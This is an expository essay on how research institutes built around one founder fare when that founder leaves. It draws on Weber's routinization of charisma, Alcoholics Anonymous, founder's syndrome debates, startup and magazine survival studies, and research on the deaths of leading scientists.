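# Founder dependence and succession in research institutes built around one scientist

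## What does it mean for a research institute to depend on its founder?

A founder-centred institute is a research organization whose reputation, funding, agenda or recruitment depends mainly on the scientist or thinker who started it. For example, a physicist might persuade a philanthropist to pay for a laboratory, or a philosopher might persuade a university to house a small centre, and for the next twenty years outsiders might use the founder's name and the institute's name almost interchangeably. Founder succession is the replacement of the founder as leader, whether through death, retirement, dismissal or choice. Some institutes have flourished for generations after their founder was replaced, and others have closed within a few years.

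Research on founder dependence is scattered. Sociologists have asked how authority passes from a remarkable person to a formal position, management researchers have studied firms and charities after their founders left, and economists have tracked scientific fields after a leading figure died. Few of them were writing about research institutes. Founder dependence has become a practical question in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, because many organizations there are so young that they have only recently had their first change of leader or have yet to have one.

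### Six channels of dependence

An institute can lean heavily on its founder in one respect and hardly at all in another. It helps to separate six channels of dependence, since each can fail without the others:

- Reputation: officials and journalists read the institute's reports because they know the founder's name.
- Money: a donor gives because she trusts the founder personally, and nothing obliges her to give to a successor.
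- Research agenda: the staff work on the problems that the founder thinks important, often in a vocabulary that the founder coined.
- Recruitment: a young researcher turns down a better-paid post elsewhere for the chance to work with the founder.
- Decisions: hiring and spending wait for the founder's word, and nobody has written down another way to settle them.
- Relations with the host: a university tolerates an awkward little centre because it wants to keep the founder on its faculty.

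In that last case, the host institution is the university or larger body that employs the staff and holds the funds. Core funding pays for an institute's general running, whoever is in charge, but the institute may lose a grant made to a named investigator when that person leaves, so two institutes with the same budget can face quite different risks.

A small organization tends to depend on its founder in several overlapping ways. *Challenge of Founder's Syndrome*, the Texas Commission on the Arts' advice to arts groups, describes a founder who embodies the mission, the fundraising and the programmes, and who alone knows where every penny of every grant went. That last detail concerns knowledge more than power. The organization can still ask a retired founder about an old grant, but it loses that knowledge if the founder dies.

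Some of this dependence is hidden while the founder is present. In *'Foundling syndrome'*, published in eJewishPhilanthropy, the consultant Avi Olitzky describes organizations that looked solid until the founder left, when their structure turned out to be habits, workarounds and personal relationships. They had strategic plans that nobody had followed and boards that had never had to decide what to measure. Olitzky offers a practitioner's impression without data, but the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that an institute's staff may be poor judges of how much they depend on one person.

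### Weber on charisma

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) gave the classic account of authority that rests on one person. He divided legitimate authority into three types. Under legal authority, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey an official only within the limits of the office. Under traditional authority, they obey the person whom custom has placed over them. Under charismatic authority, they obey someone they regard as exceptional because they personally trust that person's gifts or mission.

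Charisma in Weber's sense depends on how followers regard the leader and has little to do with charm. Weber set aside the question of whether the followers are right. The leader must also keep proving himself. If he goes too long without success, and above all if his followers stop benefiting, he is likely to lose his authority. A scientist whose standing rests on discoveries is in a similar position, though a scientific reputation probably fades more slowly than a war leader's.

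Several of the six channels already appear in Weber's description of the charismatic group. The leader calls followers to the work on the strength of their own gifts, without appointment, promotion or career (recruitment). The group relies on voluntary donations and disdains regular income (money). It has no formal rules or fixed spheres of competence, so the leader judges each case afresh (decisions). Its mission corresponds to the research agenda. Only the host has no obvious counterpart, because a purely charismatic group stands outside everyday institutions, whereas a university centre always belongs to one, with a contract for its director and salaries for its staff. Weber held that history seldom offers his types in pure form, and a typical founder-centred institute combines formal legal authority with a good deal of informal charismatic authority.

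Weber argued that charismatic authority exists in its pure form only while a group is forming, and must then become traditional, legal, or a mixture of the two. In this process, which he called the routinization of charisma, authority that rested on one person comes to rest on rules and offices. The followers, and especially the leader's staff, drive the change because they want the community to continue and also want a secure position and an ordinary family life. These interests become apparent when the leader disappears.

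Weber listed six ways in which groups find a successor. They may search for a person with certain marks, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama, or leave the choice to oracles or lots. The leader may designate an heir, or the leader's staff may designate one and seek the community's recognition. Charisma may pass by descent within a family. Or people may come to believe that ritual can transfer it, as in the consecration of a priest, so that it attaches to the office instead of the individual. Lots and heredity are rare in science, but the other methods have parallels there: the search committee that wants someone of the founder's stature, the founder who names a protégé, the senior staff who settle on one of their own, and the directorship so prestigious that it lends standing to whoever holds it.

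Weber thought the group needs more than a successor. It also needs norms for recruitment, such as training and tests of eligibility, and regular funding, because most followers will eventually have to make their living from the work. By this standard, an institute that has appointed a capable new director but still depends on gifts from the old director's friends is perhaps halfway through routinization.

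### Two founders in one cause

The American organizational scholars Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer applied Weber's idea in 1986 by comparing Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) with the National Council on Alcoholism. The two organizations make a good comparison because both had charismatic founders and worked on the same problem in the same country during the same decades.

William Wilson started AA in 1935 with Robert Smith, a doctor. AA published its basic textbook in 1939, and the Twelve Steps and Twelve Traditions gave local groups a method and organizing principles that they could apply without Wilson present. Marty Mann, the first woman to find lasting recovery in AA, founded the body that became the National Council in 1944. She argued in lectures and campaigns that alcoholism is a disease and that everyone who has it deserves care, and her work contributed to the federal law that created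 a national institute for alcohol research.

Trice and Beyer concluded that AA had carried its founder's charisma into its routines far more fully than the Council had. *How is charisma routinized?*, a dissertation that turned their theory into a computer simulation, counts five elements of charisma and five of routinization in it. The elements of routinization include an administrative apparatus separate from the founder, rites that pass the founder's charisma on to others, and written and oral traditions that preserve the message. The weekly meeting and Wilson's textbook supply the rites and traditions almost by themselves, while a lecture tour supplies neither.

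Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and AA, the successful one, is less like a research institute than the Council. AA consists of volunteers who need a room to meet in and a book. The Council had paid staff, donors and a public spokeswoman, which makes it much closer to a think tank.

Awbrey's doctoral thesis, *Becoming Bureaucratic* (2008), found that Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) did turn into a bureaucracy, although earlier researchers had admired it for outliving its founder without doing so. Awbrey attributed the change to internal struggles over legitimacy and to pressure from the surrounding field of recovery services. The thesis divides AA's history into a charismatic stage from 1934 to 1949, a patriarchal stage under the Traditions from 1950 to 1971, and a "rational" stage with a central service office from 1972 to 2003. The breaks between stages fall close to the deaths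 of the founders, Smith in November 1950 and Wilson in January 1971 (World Religions and Spirituality Project, *Alcoholics Anonymous*).

He draws a comparison with Narcotics Anonymous, which adopted essentially the same Steps, Traditions and Concepts. After a patriarchal stage, it still went through a charismatic one under a new leader between 1977 and 1982, before the office staff became dominant. Written doctrine evidently helps a group outlast a founder, but it does not determine what kind of organization comes next.

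Successful routinization can also do harm. Tournier (1979), in *Alcoholics Anonymous as Treatment and as Ideology*, argued that AA's dominance of the treatment field had held back innovation, ruled out early intervention and narrowed the range of treatments. Whether or not he was right about alcoholism, the worry applies more strongly to research. A fellowship may reasonably want to preserve its founder's teaching word for word, but an institute that preserves its founder's hypotheses that way has stopped doing research on them.

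### Founder's syndrome and its critics

People who advise charities usually discuss founder dependence as "founder's syndrome", meaning the problems that arise when a founder keeps more power than the organization's stage warrants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What to Do When Problems Arise With a Charity’s Founder* (2008) quotes a guide by Thomas McLaughlin and Addie Nelson Backlund, who trace the imbalance of power to the advantage a founder has from assembling both the board and the staff. *When Founder’s Syndrome Is Used for Personal Gain* (2021) extends the term to any leader with disproportionate influence. Its main example is a director who was not a founder but whose board left him unchecked because he had been so successful.

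The term "founder's syndrome" may misidentify the cause of the problems it describes, since leaders who are not founders can have them too. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Rediagnosing Founder's Syndrome* (2013) makes this case, listing four supposed symptoms from the literature that also occur in organizations not led by a founder: grandiosity, inability to delegate, failure to manage a smooth exit, and stubborn devotion to the original vision. Lawrence Small, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in the 2000s, showed grandiosity and an inability to delegate as soon as he arrived. Bank of America had no successor ready when its chief announced his retirement in 2009, and slightly more than half of companies in a 2010 survey could not have named a successor immediately. The diagnosis is also nearly impossible to contest, because its proponents count denial as a symptom.

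Evidence that founders weaken their boards is thin. In 2002 Stephen Block and Steven Rosenberg published a survey comparing founder-led nonprofits in Colorado with others, and in 2013 a contributor to Nonprofit Quarterly could find no other empirical study. Board members had term limits in 31 percent of the founder-led organizations, compared with 49 percent of the others. Boards met at least quarterly in 80 percent of the founder-led group and 87 percent of the rest. But more of the founder-led organizations had reviewed their mission in the past year, and more had full participation at board meetings. Block and Rosenberg saw considerable truth in the stories about founders, while the contributor called the results inconclusive. I would agree with the contributor if not for the term limits, because a board whose members never rotate remains the founder's own selection. Even that gap may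 partly reflect size, since the founder-led organizations had smaller budgets and small charities tend to have fewer formal rules.

Another line of criticism treats the conflict as a normal stage of growth. *Founders Syndrome Article* (2019) calls it a nonprofit's adolescence, when the small founding group has to admit outsiders, and says the trouble starts when someone first sees a need for change. On this view, the habits that built the organization later cause friction, even though the founder's character has not changed.

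Blaming the board instead of the founder is also difficult, though, because a founder who picked the board and kept it ignorant of its responsibilities is part of the same problem. Cathy Barr and Susanna Kislenko wrote a guide after interviewing 34 founders and board members, and they discussed it with PANL Perspectives, a Carleton University outlet on the nonprofit sector. Their biggest finding was that board members do not know what their responsibilities are, which fits the governance explanation. But Barr added that founders sometimes deliberately keep their boards from knowing. An institute inside a university may have no board, and then the host is the only check on the founder.

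The critics make a stronger case about the remedy. Nonprofit Quarterly warns that a founder can also leave too early, before the rest of the organization has absorbed the vision. In research, where the founder's judgement about which problems matter may be the institute's main asset, leaving too early deserves at least as much attention as staying too long.

### What counts as survival

Arguments about whether an institute "survived" its founder often go wrong because people use the word to mean different things. It can refer to at least five outcomes, and in practice an institute may achieve some of them without the others.

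| Outcome | What continues | What may have gone |
|---|---|---|
| The legal body continues | The registered organization, its name and its accounts | The original purpose, or most of the researchers |
| The mission continues | Work on the founder's questions | The quality of that work |
| Research quality holds | Results that other scientists value | The founder's questions, if the staff have moved to new ones |
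| Absorption | Staff or projects, inside a larger body | Independence, including the freedom to choose problems |
| Only spin-offs and ideas remain | New organizations that former staff started, and concepts that others use | The institute itself |

AA easily passes the first two tests, with about two million members by its own count, but by Tournier's argument it did badly on something like the third. The last outcome would look like a failure in any register of organizations, yet a founder who cared mainly about the ideas might prefer it to a well-funded institute where they had been forgotten. Researchers who study large numbers of organizations usually measure the failure rate, which is the chance that an organization open at the start of a given period closes during it. This measure suits restaurants, but for research institutes it covers only the first row of the table, and it may count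 an absorption as a failure or miss it, depending on how the researchers define closure.

### How founders leave

How the founder leaves determines which channels break, and how suddenly. Death can break all six at once, and the person who could have explained the undocumented parts is gone. Retirement usually comes with notice, so the founder can introduce a successor to donors and, in Weber's terms, pass on some legitimacy by designating that successor.

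A founder may also move to another role, as president, chief scientist or board member. This can be the least disruptive way to leave, because the founder's name and donors stay with the institute while someone else takes over the management. But if staff keep taking their questions to the founder, the founder may in effect still be running the institute. Dismissal by a board or host is more disruptive, because the successor takes over without the founder's support and loyal staff may leave to start a spin-off. Finally, the host may close the institute while the founder still leads it, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

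Founders tend to retire when their institutes are in good order, and boards tend to dismiss them when their institutes are in trouble. A simple comparison of outcomes would therefore make retirement look responsible for good results that were already on the way. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of losing a founder look instead for sudden deaths, which happen at both thriving and struggling organizations.

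## What do studies of organizations show when a founder leaves?

Management researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether changing leaders helps or harms an organization, and each side has evidence. Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, sorted the earlier work into three rival hypotheses.

According to the renewal hypothesis, a new leader benefits an organization. Newcomers bring more recent information about the outside world, and a fast-growing organization may need a manager more than an entrepreneur. Singh and colleagues found in 1986 that organizations were more likely to survive after changing their chief executive.

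According to the disruption hypothesis, a change of leader upsets routines, interrupts the chain of command and makes staff worry about their jobs. The sociologist Oscar Grusky described a vicious circle in which poor results lead to the leader's dismissal, and the disruption makes results worse. Losing a founder should do more harm than losing a later manager, since founders tend to care more about the organization and often own much of it. In a young organization, jobs and lines of communication have grown up around the founder, so the successor may take over a post that nobody has defined.

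Other researchers concluded that changing the leader makes no difference to performance. Gamson and Scotch reanalysed Grusky's own data on baseball teams and saw no rise or fall in performance after a team changed its manager. In the 1990s several researchers compared founder-run firms with other firms and found no difference in financial performance either. If they are right, an organization's structure and environment constrain any leader so tightly that replacing one is mostly symbolic.

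### Founders do not leave at random

The disagreement arises partly because a founder's departure often reflects how the organization is already doing. Some founders leave because the money is running out, but others can be pushed out after a success. Wasserman's *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003) studied succession at 202 Internet firms using event-history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an event in each period depends on what has happened up to then. Founders became much more likely to lose the chief executive's job when the firm finished its product and each time it raised money from outside investors. In a recorded talk, STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), Wasserman remarks that founders throw parties at these milestones even though each one makes them more likely to be replaced.

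In an interview with Voyles, Wasserman said that 52 percent of the founder-CEOs in his data had lost the post by the third round of financing, and that nearly three-quarters of those had not stepped down voluntarily. Investors who have paid for a say in who runs a firm tend to use it. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* notes that venture-backed firms replace their founders at much higher rates than other firms, often because the investors believe it is best for the business.

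Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) sampled several industries and found the same paradox, insofar as raising money counts as success. They also found that founders were more likely to keep the job when the top management team had more specialized technical knowledge. A research institute would usually fit that description, so its founder might last longer than the founder of a software firm.

Correcting for these biases can reverse a result. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found in a simple comparison that venture-backed startups that replaced a founder did worse than those that didn't. They then used changes that 14 US states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, the contracts that stop employees from moving to a rival. The changes altered the supply of outside executives a startup could hire, for reasons unrelated to the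 startup's own performance. When Ewens and Marx isolated the replacements that resulted from those changes, they found that replacing a founder improved performance. The simple comparison probably gave the opposite result because investors were replacing founders at startups already in trouble.

This is good evidence for renewal, but it covers only cases in which investors wanted a new leader and a suitable executive was available. It would be rash to extend it to cases where the founder dies suddenly or the institute has no pool of outside candidates.

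### American magazines, 1741–1860

Haveman and Khaire suspected that a founder's departure might renew an organization, disrupt it or make no difference, depending on the conditions, and they tested this on early American magazines. They used 81 histories, checklists and other secondary sources to compile records of 2,593 magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, of which 2,040 closed during that time. The records include 256 departures of founding editors and 241 of founding publishers.

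Magazines resemble research institutes more than most businesses do. They publish ideas, many have existed to promote a cause, and some have taken nearly all their contents from one person. Charles Brockden Brown wrote almost all the original material in the *Literary Magazine and American Register*, which ran from 1803 to 1807.

The researchers counted a magazine as failed when it permanently ceased publication. They did not count temporary suspensions or mergers, so a title that disappeared by absorption does not appear among the failures. They then modelled the failure rate at age t, written r(t):

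r(t) = exp[β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + γ log t]

Each x is a feature of the magazine, such as an urban location or the departure of its founding editor, and each β is a coefficient estimated from the data. Because the features enter through an exponential, a magazine with a yes-or-no feature whose coefficient is β closes at e^β times the rate of one that matches it on everything else in the model. The term with γ accounts for age. In the model that adds founders' departures, γ is −0.410, so the failure rate falls by about a quarter when a magazine's age doubles.

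The departure of a founding editor was associated with an estimated closure rate about 1.74 times as high (coefficient 0.553, e^0.553 ≈ 1.74). Across the whole dataset, about 12 of every 100 magazines in print closed each year (2,040 closures in 16,640 yearly records), so a rate 1.74 times as high would be about 21 per 100.

| Founder who left | Coefficient (standard error) | Failure rate, relative to no departure | 95 percent range |
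|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | 0.553 (0.224) | 1.74 times | 1.12 to 2.70 |
| Publisher | 0.349 (0.201) | 1.42 times | 0.96 to 2.10 |

The range for publishers includes 1, so losing a founding publisher may have had no effect. Editors chose the articles and set the tone, while publishers handled finances and printing. Haveman and Khaire took the result as confirmation that an organization suffers more from losing the person who shapes its core work.

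That contrast is weaker than it looks. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, and the gap between the coefficients, 0.204, is smaller than its standard error, which would be about 0.30 if the two estimates were independent. The magazine results are good reason to worry about losing the person who sets the agenda, but they do not show that an institute would suffer little from losing the person who raises the money.

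Haveman and Khaire reported that strongly ideological magazines lasted longer on the whole than weakly ideological ones but suffered more when their founding editor left. To measure ideology, they counted words expressing zeal or commitment in the prospectuses of 120 magazines, then gave every magazine the ideology level of its type. Religious and social reform magazines rated as strongly ideological, and general, literary, medical and scientific ones as weakly so. Zeal had given the strongly ideological magazines their reason to exist, and an equally zealous successor is hard to find. Haveman and Khaire also reported that losing a founder who had been both editor and publisher was especially harmful to these magazines.

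The published table labels its ideology scale with 1 as high and 3 as low. On that scale, the positive interaction between an editor's departure and ideology (0.427) would mean that the least ideological magazines suffered most, the opposite of the finding described in the text. A misprinted label seems more likely than a misreading, because the text is consistent throughout. But the interaction can't reliably be used to calculate a figure for a particular type of magazine, such as an abolitionist monthly.

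Some magazines were affiliated with a church, a college or a learned society, which is the nearest thing in these data to a host institution. Affiliated magazines closed at about 0.63 times the rate of independent ones (a coefficient of −0.455). But there is little evidence that affiliation reduced the harm of losing a founding editor. Across all magazines, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. When Haveman and Khaire let it vary with ideology, they reported a result at P < .06 and concluded that only ideological magazines benefited. The evidence for that may be weaker than reported, because an estimate of −0.281 with a standard error of 0.170 gives a two-sided P of about 0.10.

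A more serious difficulty is that these 256 editors left for many different reasons. Haveman and Khaire measured departures at the start of each year and closures during it, so the departures came first, but an editor who saw subscriptions falling had good reason to leave before the magazine closed. They had no reliable circulation figures for many magazines, so they could not separate these departures from the rest. The figure of 1.74 therefore probably combines the harm of losing an editor with the effect of whatever made the editor leave. Haveman and Khaire's sources also covered only about 40 percent of the magazines ever published, and missed mainly small and short-lived ones.

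### When the founder dies

Studies of founders' early deaths avoid most of this problem. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) covers 16,127 Norwegian firms that started between 1999 and 2007 with one majority owner and at least one employee (possibly the owner). In 205 of these firms, the majority owner had died by the end of 2010.

Founders who died were older and richer than the others, so a fair comparison required matching their firms with similar ones. Becker and Hvide paired each of the 205 firms whose founder died with one founded in the same year whose founder lived. They used characteristics such as the founder's age and wealth to estimate how likely each founder was to die, then picked the closest match. They compared how the firms in each pair developed before and after the death. In the year before it, the paired firms did not differ significantly on any measure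 of performance, which suggests that the deaths mostly came as a surprise or that any illness had not yet damaged the firm.

One to two years after a founder's death, a firm was 13 percentage points less likely to still be active than its matched twin, and after three to five years it was 14 points less likely. Sales were about 51 percent lower on average, counting closed firms as having no sales. Becker and Hvide found no recovery, though they had expected one after an initial dip.

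Of the firms that lost their founder, 20 percent went bankrupt before 2010, compared with 10 percent of the twins. Because creditors take control in a Norwegian bankruptcy, these figures suggest that the heirs were not simply winding up businesses they did not want. Sales and assets fell among the better performers too, from the median up to the 90th percentile.

To separate the founder's own importance from the disruption that any abrupt change of leader might cause, Becker and Hvide compared 142 deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with 114 deaths of chief executives who had not. The founders' deaths did much more damage. The deaths of minority owners had little or no effect, and a founder's death mattered mainly where the founder had worked in the firm day to day. The effects also seemed somewhat stronger in industries with better-educated founders and more spending on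 research, although most of these differences were not statistically significant.

The published version of the study, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), is much larger, with nearly 1,500 deaths. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the study covers 73,000 firms and defines a founder as anyone who held at least 10 percent of the shares at the start. After a founder died, small startups mainly became less likely to survive, while larger ones mostly stayed open but grew less, with sales about 60 percent lower.

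The published study, which used a bigger sample, is less reassuring for mature organizations than the 2015 version. In 2015, Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest fifth of firms and only a weak one in firms more than seven years old. In the published study, larger startups also suffered heavily, and Monash Business School reports a major and lasting fall in sales even among startups more than eight years old. The two versions may define small and large differently, but it would be unwise to assume that an organization no longer depends on its founder after seven years or at a dozen staff.

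Monash Business School also gives an example of how slowly the consequences can unfold. John Ilhan, who founded the Australian mobile phone chain Crazy John's, died suddenly in October 2007. By the following year his widow had sold her 75 percent stake to Vodafone, and less than five years after that Vodafone announced it would close the shops. A study that ended two years after his death would have missed the closure, because the chain was still open under its new owner.

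It is still uncertain how much of this damage comes from losing the founder specifically. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) used premature deaths in American startups to study non-founders who joined in the first year. Losing one of them reduced employment and revenue for at least ten years, while losing someone who joined later caused only a small, temporary decline. This is hard to reconcile with the Norwegian working paper, where the deaths of employees who also held a minority stake had no significant effect. If Choi and colleagues are right, some of the performance that appears to depend on the founder actually depends on the whole early team.

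These results are compatible with Ewens and Marx's finding that replacing a founder improves performance. Investors who replace a founder choose the moment and can line up a successor beforehand, and Wasserman observed that many founders stay in the firm under the new chief executive. None of this is possible when a founder dies. The Norwegian results therefore probably overstate the harm that an orderly retirement would do, and the American results on replacement are weak evidence of what would happen to an organization that had made no plans.

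### Does the organization become freer to change?

People often assume that a founder holds an organization back. Founders can be short-sighted about what they created, and a successor with no stake in the original plan should find it easier to abandon. If so, an institute might gain from a founder's departure by dropping stale research questions.

*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (Kim and Kim, 2024) compares American startups that lost a founder to premature death with similar ones whose founder stayed. According to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, the data covered 33,000 startups between 1990 and 2015, and the study measured change by whether a firm switched its industry or location. Startups that lost a founder were about 24 percent less likely to make such a switch. The effect was stronger in recessions, when a firm might most need to adapt.

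Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* reports a larger drop, of about 50 percent, for the same research. That figure may reflect the recession years, but neither account explains the difference, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Kim and Kim explain the effect by arguing that change takes resources, which a founder is unusually well placed to bring together. Rice Business gives the example of J. Willard Marriott, who turned a root beer stand into a restaurant chain because cold weather hurt his sales, then went into hotels when he noticed how many of his customers were travelling. An employee might have had the same idea but lacked the standing to carry it out. The effect was weaker where the founder had long experience in the industry, and Kim and Kim suggest that such founders can reinforce the status quo.

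Switching industry is a crude measure with no exact equivalent in research. Staff who still work on the founder's problems five years later may be stuck, or they may be right that the problems are important. Even so, these results give reason to doubt that a successor will refresh an institute's agenda simply by not being the founder. An acting director with a one-year contract and a board full of the founder's friends is in a weak position to close a programme the founder started.

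### From firms to research institutes

The Norwegian firms were about the size of a small university centre or a young think tank. Their median staff in the first year was three, and in the 2015 study the damage was still substantial among firms with five to eight employees. The findings may not apply to a large institute with several department heads, since these studies didn't test any.

The finding on ideology probably applies unevenly to research institutes. Haveman and Khaire placed scientific and medical journals among the least ideological magazines. A laboratory that shares its methods and standards with the rest of its discipline is similar, since others in the discipline could take it over. A think tank whose founder set out to change policy is more like a reform magazine, and so are many AI safety organizations, whose founders often started them to give a warning that few others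 took seriously at the time. A competent outsider may not be good enough for these organizations, because their donors and staff want someone who believes in the cause.

A startup has to keep finding customers, so trouble soon shows up in its sales. An institute with a three-year grant and staff paid by the university, however, could carry on for some time after losing much of what made it worth funding. Failure rates among firms therefore probably overstate how quickly an institute would close.

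Founders of research institutes also face less pressure to leave than founders of companies. Investors who buy shares in a company gain a say over who runs it, but a donor who gives a second grant usually gains no vote. Wasserman's paradox of success is therefore unlikely to operate in most institutes, and their founders may well stay until they choose to leave, die or fall out with the host. The benefits that Ewens and Marx found also depend on a supply of capable outside executives, and a specialized research field may have only three or four people who could lead an institute, all of whom already have jobs.

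Startups and research institutes seem most alike in how losing a founder affects staffing. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, used founders' premature deaths to study who stays afterwards. Staff turnover rose significantly after a founder's departure, and it rose more in older and larger startups, the opposite of what one would expect if organizations outgrew their founders. The effect was stronger among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. In an institute, those people are the most likely to know why the founder dropped one line of research and kept another. They are also the most obvious successors, and the institute could lose them within a year or two of losing its founder.

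None of these researchers could measure whether an organization's ideas got better or worse, because a firm's accounts do not record that. Economists have tried to measure this in science by tracking what other researchers published after a leading scientist died.

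## What does research lose when a leading scientist is gone?

When a leading scientist dies, former collaborators usually publish less, while researchers who never worked with that scientist may publish more on the same problems. The economist Pierre Azoulay and co-authors have measured both effects in American biomedical research, where databases cover papers, grants and medical school faculty.

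Like the researchers who studied firms, the economists used deaths because other departures can reflect how the work was already going. Comparing output before and after a death isn't enough, because productivity rises and falls over a career and the number of journals keeps growing. The economists therefore matched each co-author with someone of similar career age and publication record who had worked with an equally eminent scientist who was still alive.

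Suppose the output of a dead scientist's co-authors falls from 4 papers a year to 3.5, while that of their controls rises from 4 to 4.2. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a loss of 0.7 papers a year. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups' output would have changed by the same amount if nobody had died. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the two groups had similar trends before the death.

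### What co-authors lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that after 112 eminent life scientists died, their collaborators' quality-adjusted publications fell by a lasting 5 to 8 percent. The working paper (2008, revised July 2009) has the same sample and range, and gives the supporting detail.

Azoulay and colleagues began with 10,349 elite scientists, about 5 percent of the relevant workforce, who qualified through heavy funding, many citations, patents, academy membership or early prizes. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003 at the age of 67 or younger while still doing research. The researchers excluded 136 whose deaths colleagues could have expected. The remaining 112 died at an average age of 57, and each had about 47 co-authors on medical school faculties.

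Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for quality by weighting each paper by the average number of citations to articles in its journal, a crude measure that treats every article in a journal alike. On this measure, co-authors published 8.2 percent less than their controls after the scientist's death. Excluding papers written with the dead scientist, the gap was about 5.3 percent, so most of the loss was in work the star had not co-written. As a check, they assigned invented dates of death to the control group and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

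The size of the estimate is less settled than its direction. In an early draft, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2007) estimated a fall of 8 to 18 percent from a sample of 137 scientists. In their December 2008 draft, with 161 scientists, they estimated 5 to 10 percent.

The loss built up slowly, becoming statistically significant only three to four years after the death, and Azoulay and colleagues found no recovery. They suggest that co-authors took time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many would not have felt the absence until they next applied for a grant, since National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants typically run for three to five years.

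### Which co-authors lose most

The closest collaborators, who lost a partner in the middle of a project, lost only slightly more output than other co-authors, and the difference could have been chance. Co-authors who had written ten or more papers with the star increased their output with other people by about 6 percent, although that estimate is also imprecise. The increase made up for only part of what they lost.

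Similarity of topic mattered more. Azoulay and colleagues compared the keywords on each co-author's own papers with those on the star's. Their coefficients together imply that the quarter of co-authors with the greatest overlap lost about 17 percent of their output, against 6.5 percent for the rest. The 12.2 percent given in their text appears to be only the extra loss for the high-overlap group. The difference between the groups is barely statistically significant, so it could be much smaller than these estimates. Losses also seem to have been larger when the star's work was heavily cited. They were smaller for more experienced co-authors, and indistinguishable from zero for those more than 25 years into their careers.

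Azoulay and colleagues concluded that co-authors who lost a star had mainly lost a source of ideas. If stars had helped by steering money and introductions towards their co-authors, then former trainees and the co-authors of stars who sat on NIH review panels should have lost more than others, but neither group did. The researchers could not rule out that some stars had used their influence with journal editors.

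This suggests that losing the founder would harm a founder-centred institute mainly through its research agenda. A junior researcher working on the founder's own problem would probably be affected more than a senior colleague in the same building who works on a different subject.

### What happens to the rest of the field

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked beyond co-authors to everyone else who published on the same problems. The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. The sample was 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. About 41 percent died suddenly and 51 percent after a long illness, and the main results hold for both groups.

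The economists defined subfields by starting with every paper on which the star was last author in the five years before death, because the head of the laboratory is listed last in the life sciences. For each of these papers, they used a feature of PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature, to collect the papers closest to it in subject, and they counted each resulting cluster as one subfield. PubMed's algorithm compares titles, abstracts and keywords and ignores citations and collaborations, so a rival's paper is as likely to be included as a collaborator's.

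Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, and each paper defines a subfield. One subfield consists of the 72 papers related to his 1998 article on how budding yeast forms spores. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total, averaging about 76 papers each by the time of the star's death.

For controls, Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers in the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star within five years of the dead one's age. They then built subfields around those papers in the same way, 31,142 in all. Their model of the number of papers y in subfield i in year t is:

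E[yᵢₜ] = exp[β₀ + β₁Afterᵢₜ + β₂(Afterᵢₜ × Diedᵢ) + f(ageᵢₜ) + δₜ + γᵢ]

*After* changes from 0 to 1 in the year after the star's death, with the same date used for control subfields. *Died* is 1 only for subfields that lost their star. The remaining terms account for the subfield's age, its permanent characteristics and the calendar year. β₂ is the effect of the death, and e^β₂ − 1 expresses it as a percentage.

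| Who wrote the papers | Change in papers (95 percent range) | Change in NIH awards (95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|
| The star's former co-authors | −20.7% (−29 to −11) | −23% (−34 to −11) |
| Everyone else | +8.6% (+3 to +15) | +12% (+5 to +19) |
| All authors together | +5.2% (−1 to +11) | +5% (−2 to +12) |

The total can rise even though co-authors' output falls by a much larger percentage than everyone else's grows, because co-authors wrote only about 11 percent of the papers in a typical subfield. For every 100 papers, their output would drop from 11 to about 9, while everyone else's would grow from 89 to about 97. The estimated range for the change in the total includes zero, so it is less certain that the whole subfield grows than that output shifts from one group to the other. The American Economic Association's summary, *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), puts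 the subfield's growth at around 7 percent, somewhat above the published estimate.

This growth is relative to the controls. In the raw averages, activity in both sets of subfields peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but outsiders' papers declined more slowly where the star had died.

The additional papers were good, at least by citations. The number of outsiders' papers in the most cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least cited quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from newcomers to the subfield rather than the star's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and growth was strongest among papers that did not cite the star.

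Science as a whole may not have gained. The newcomers' total output did not change, so they wrote these papers instead of papers in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues did not measure what those subfields lost.

### Why outsiders stayed away

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders stayed away because they saw little point in challenging a dominant figure. Few stars were in a position to keep them out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel and only three edited a journal. After the death of a star with above-median citations, outsiders published about 13 percent more papers, compared with 4 percent more after the death of a less-cited star. The gap was wider when they divided the stars by grant funding, at 18 percent for the better-funded stars and 1 percent for the rest.

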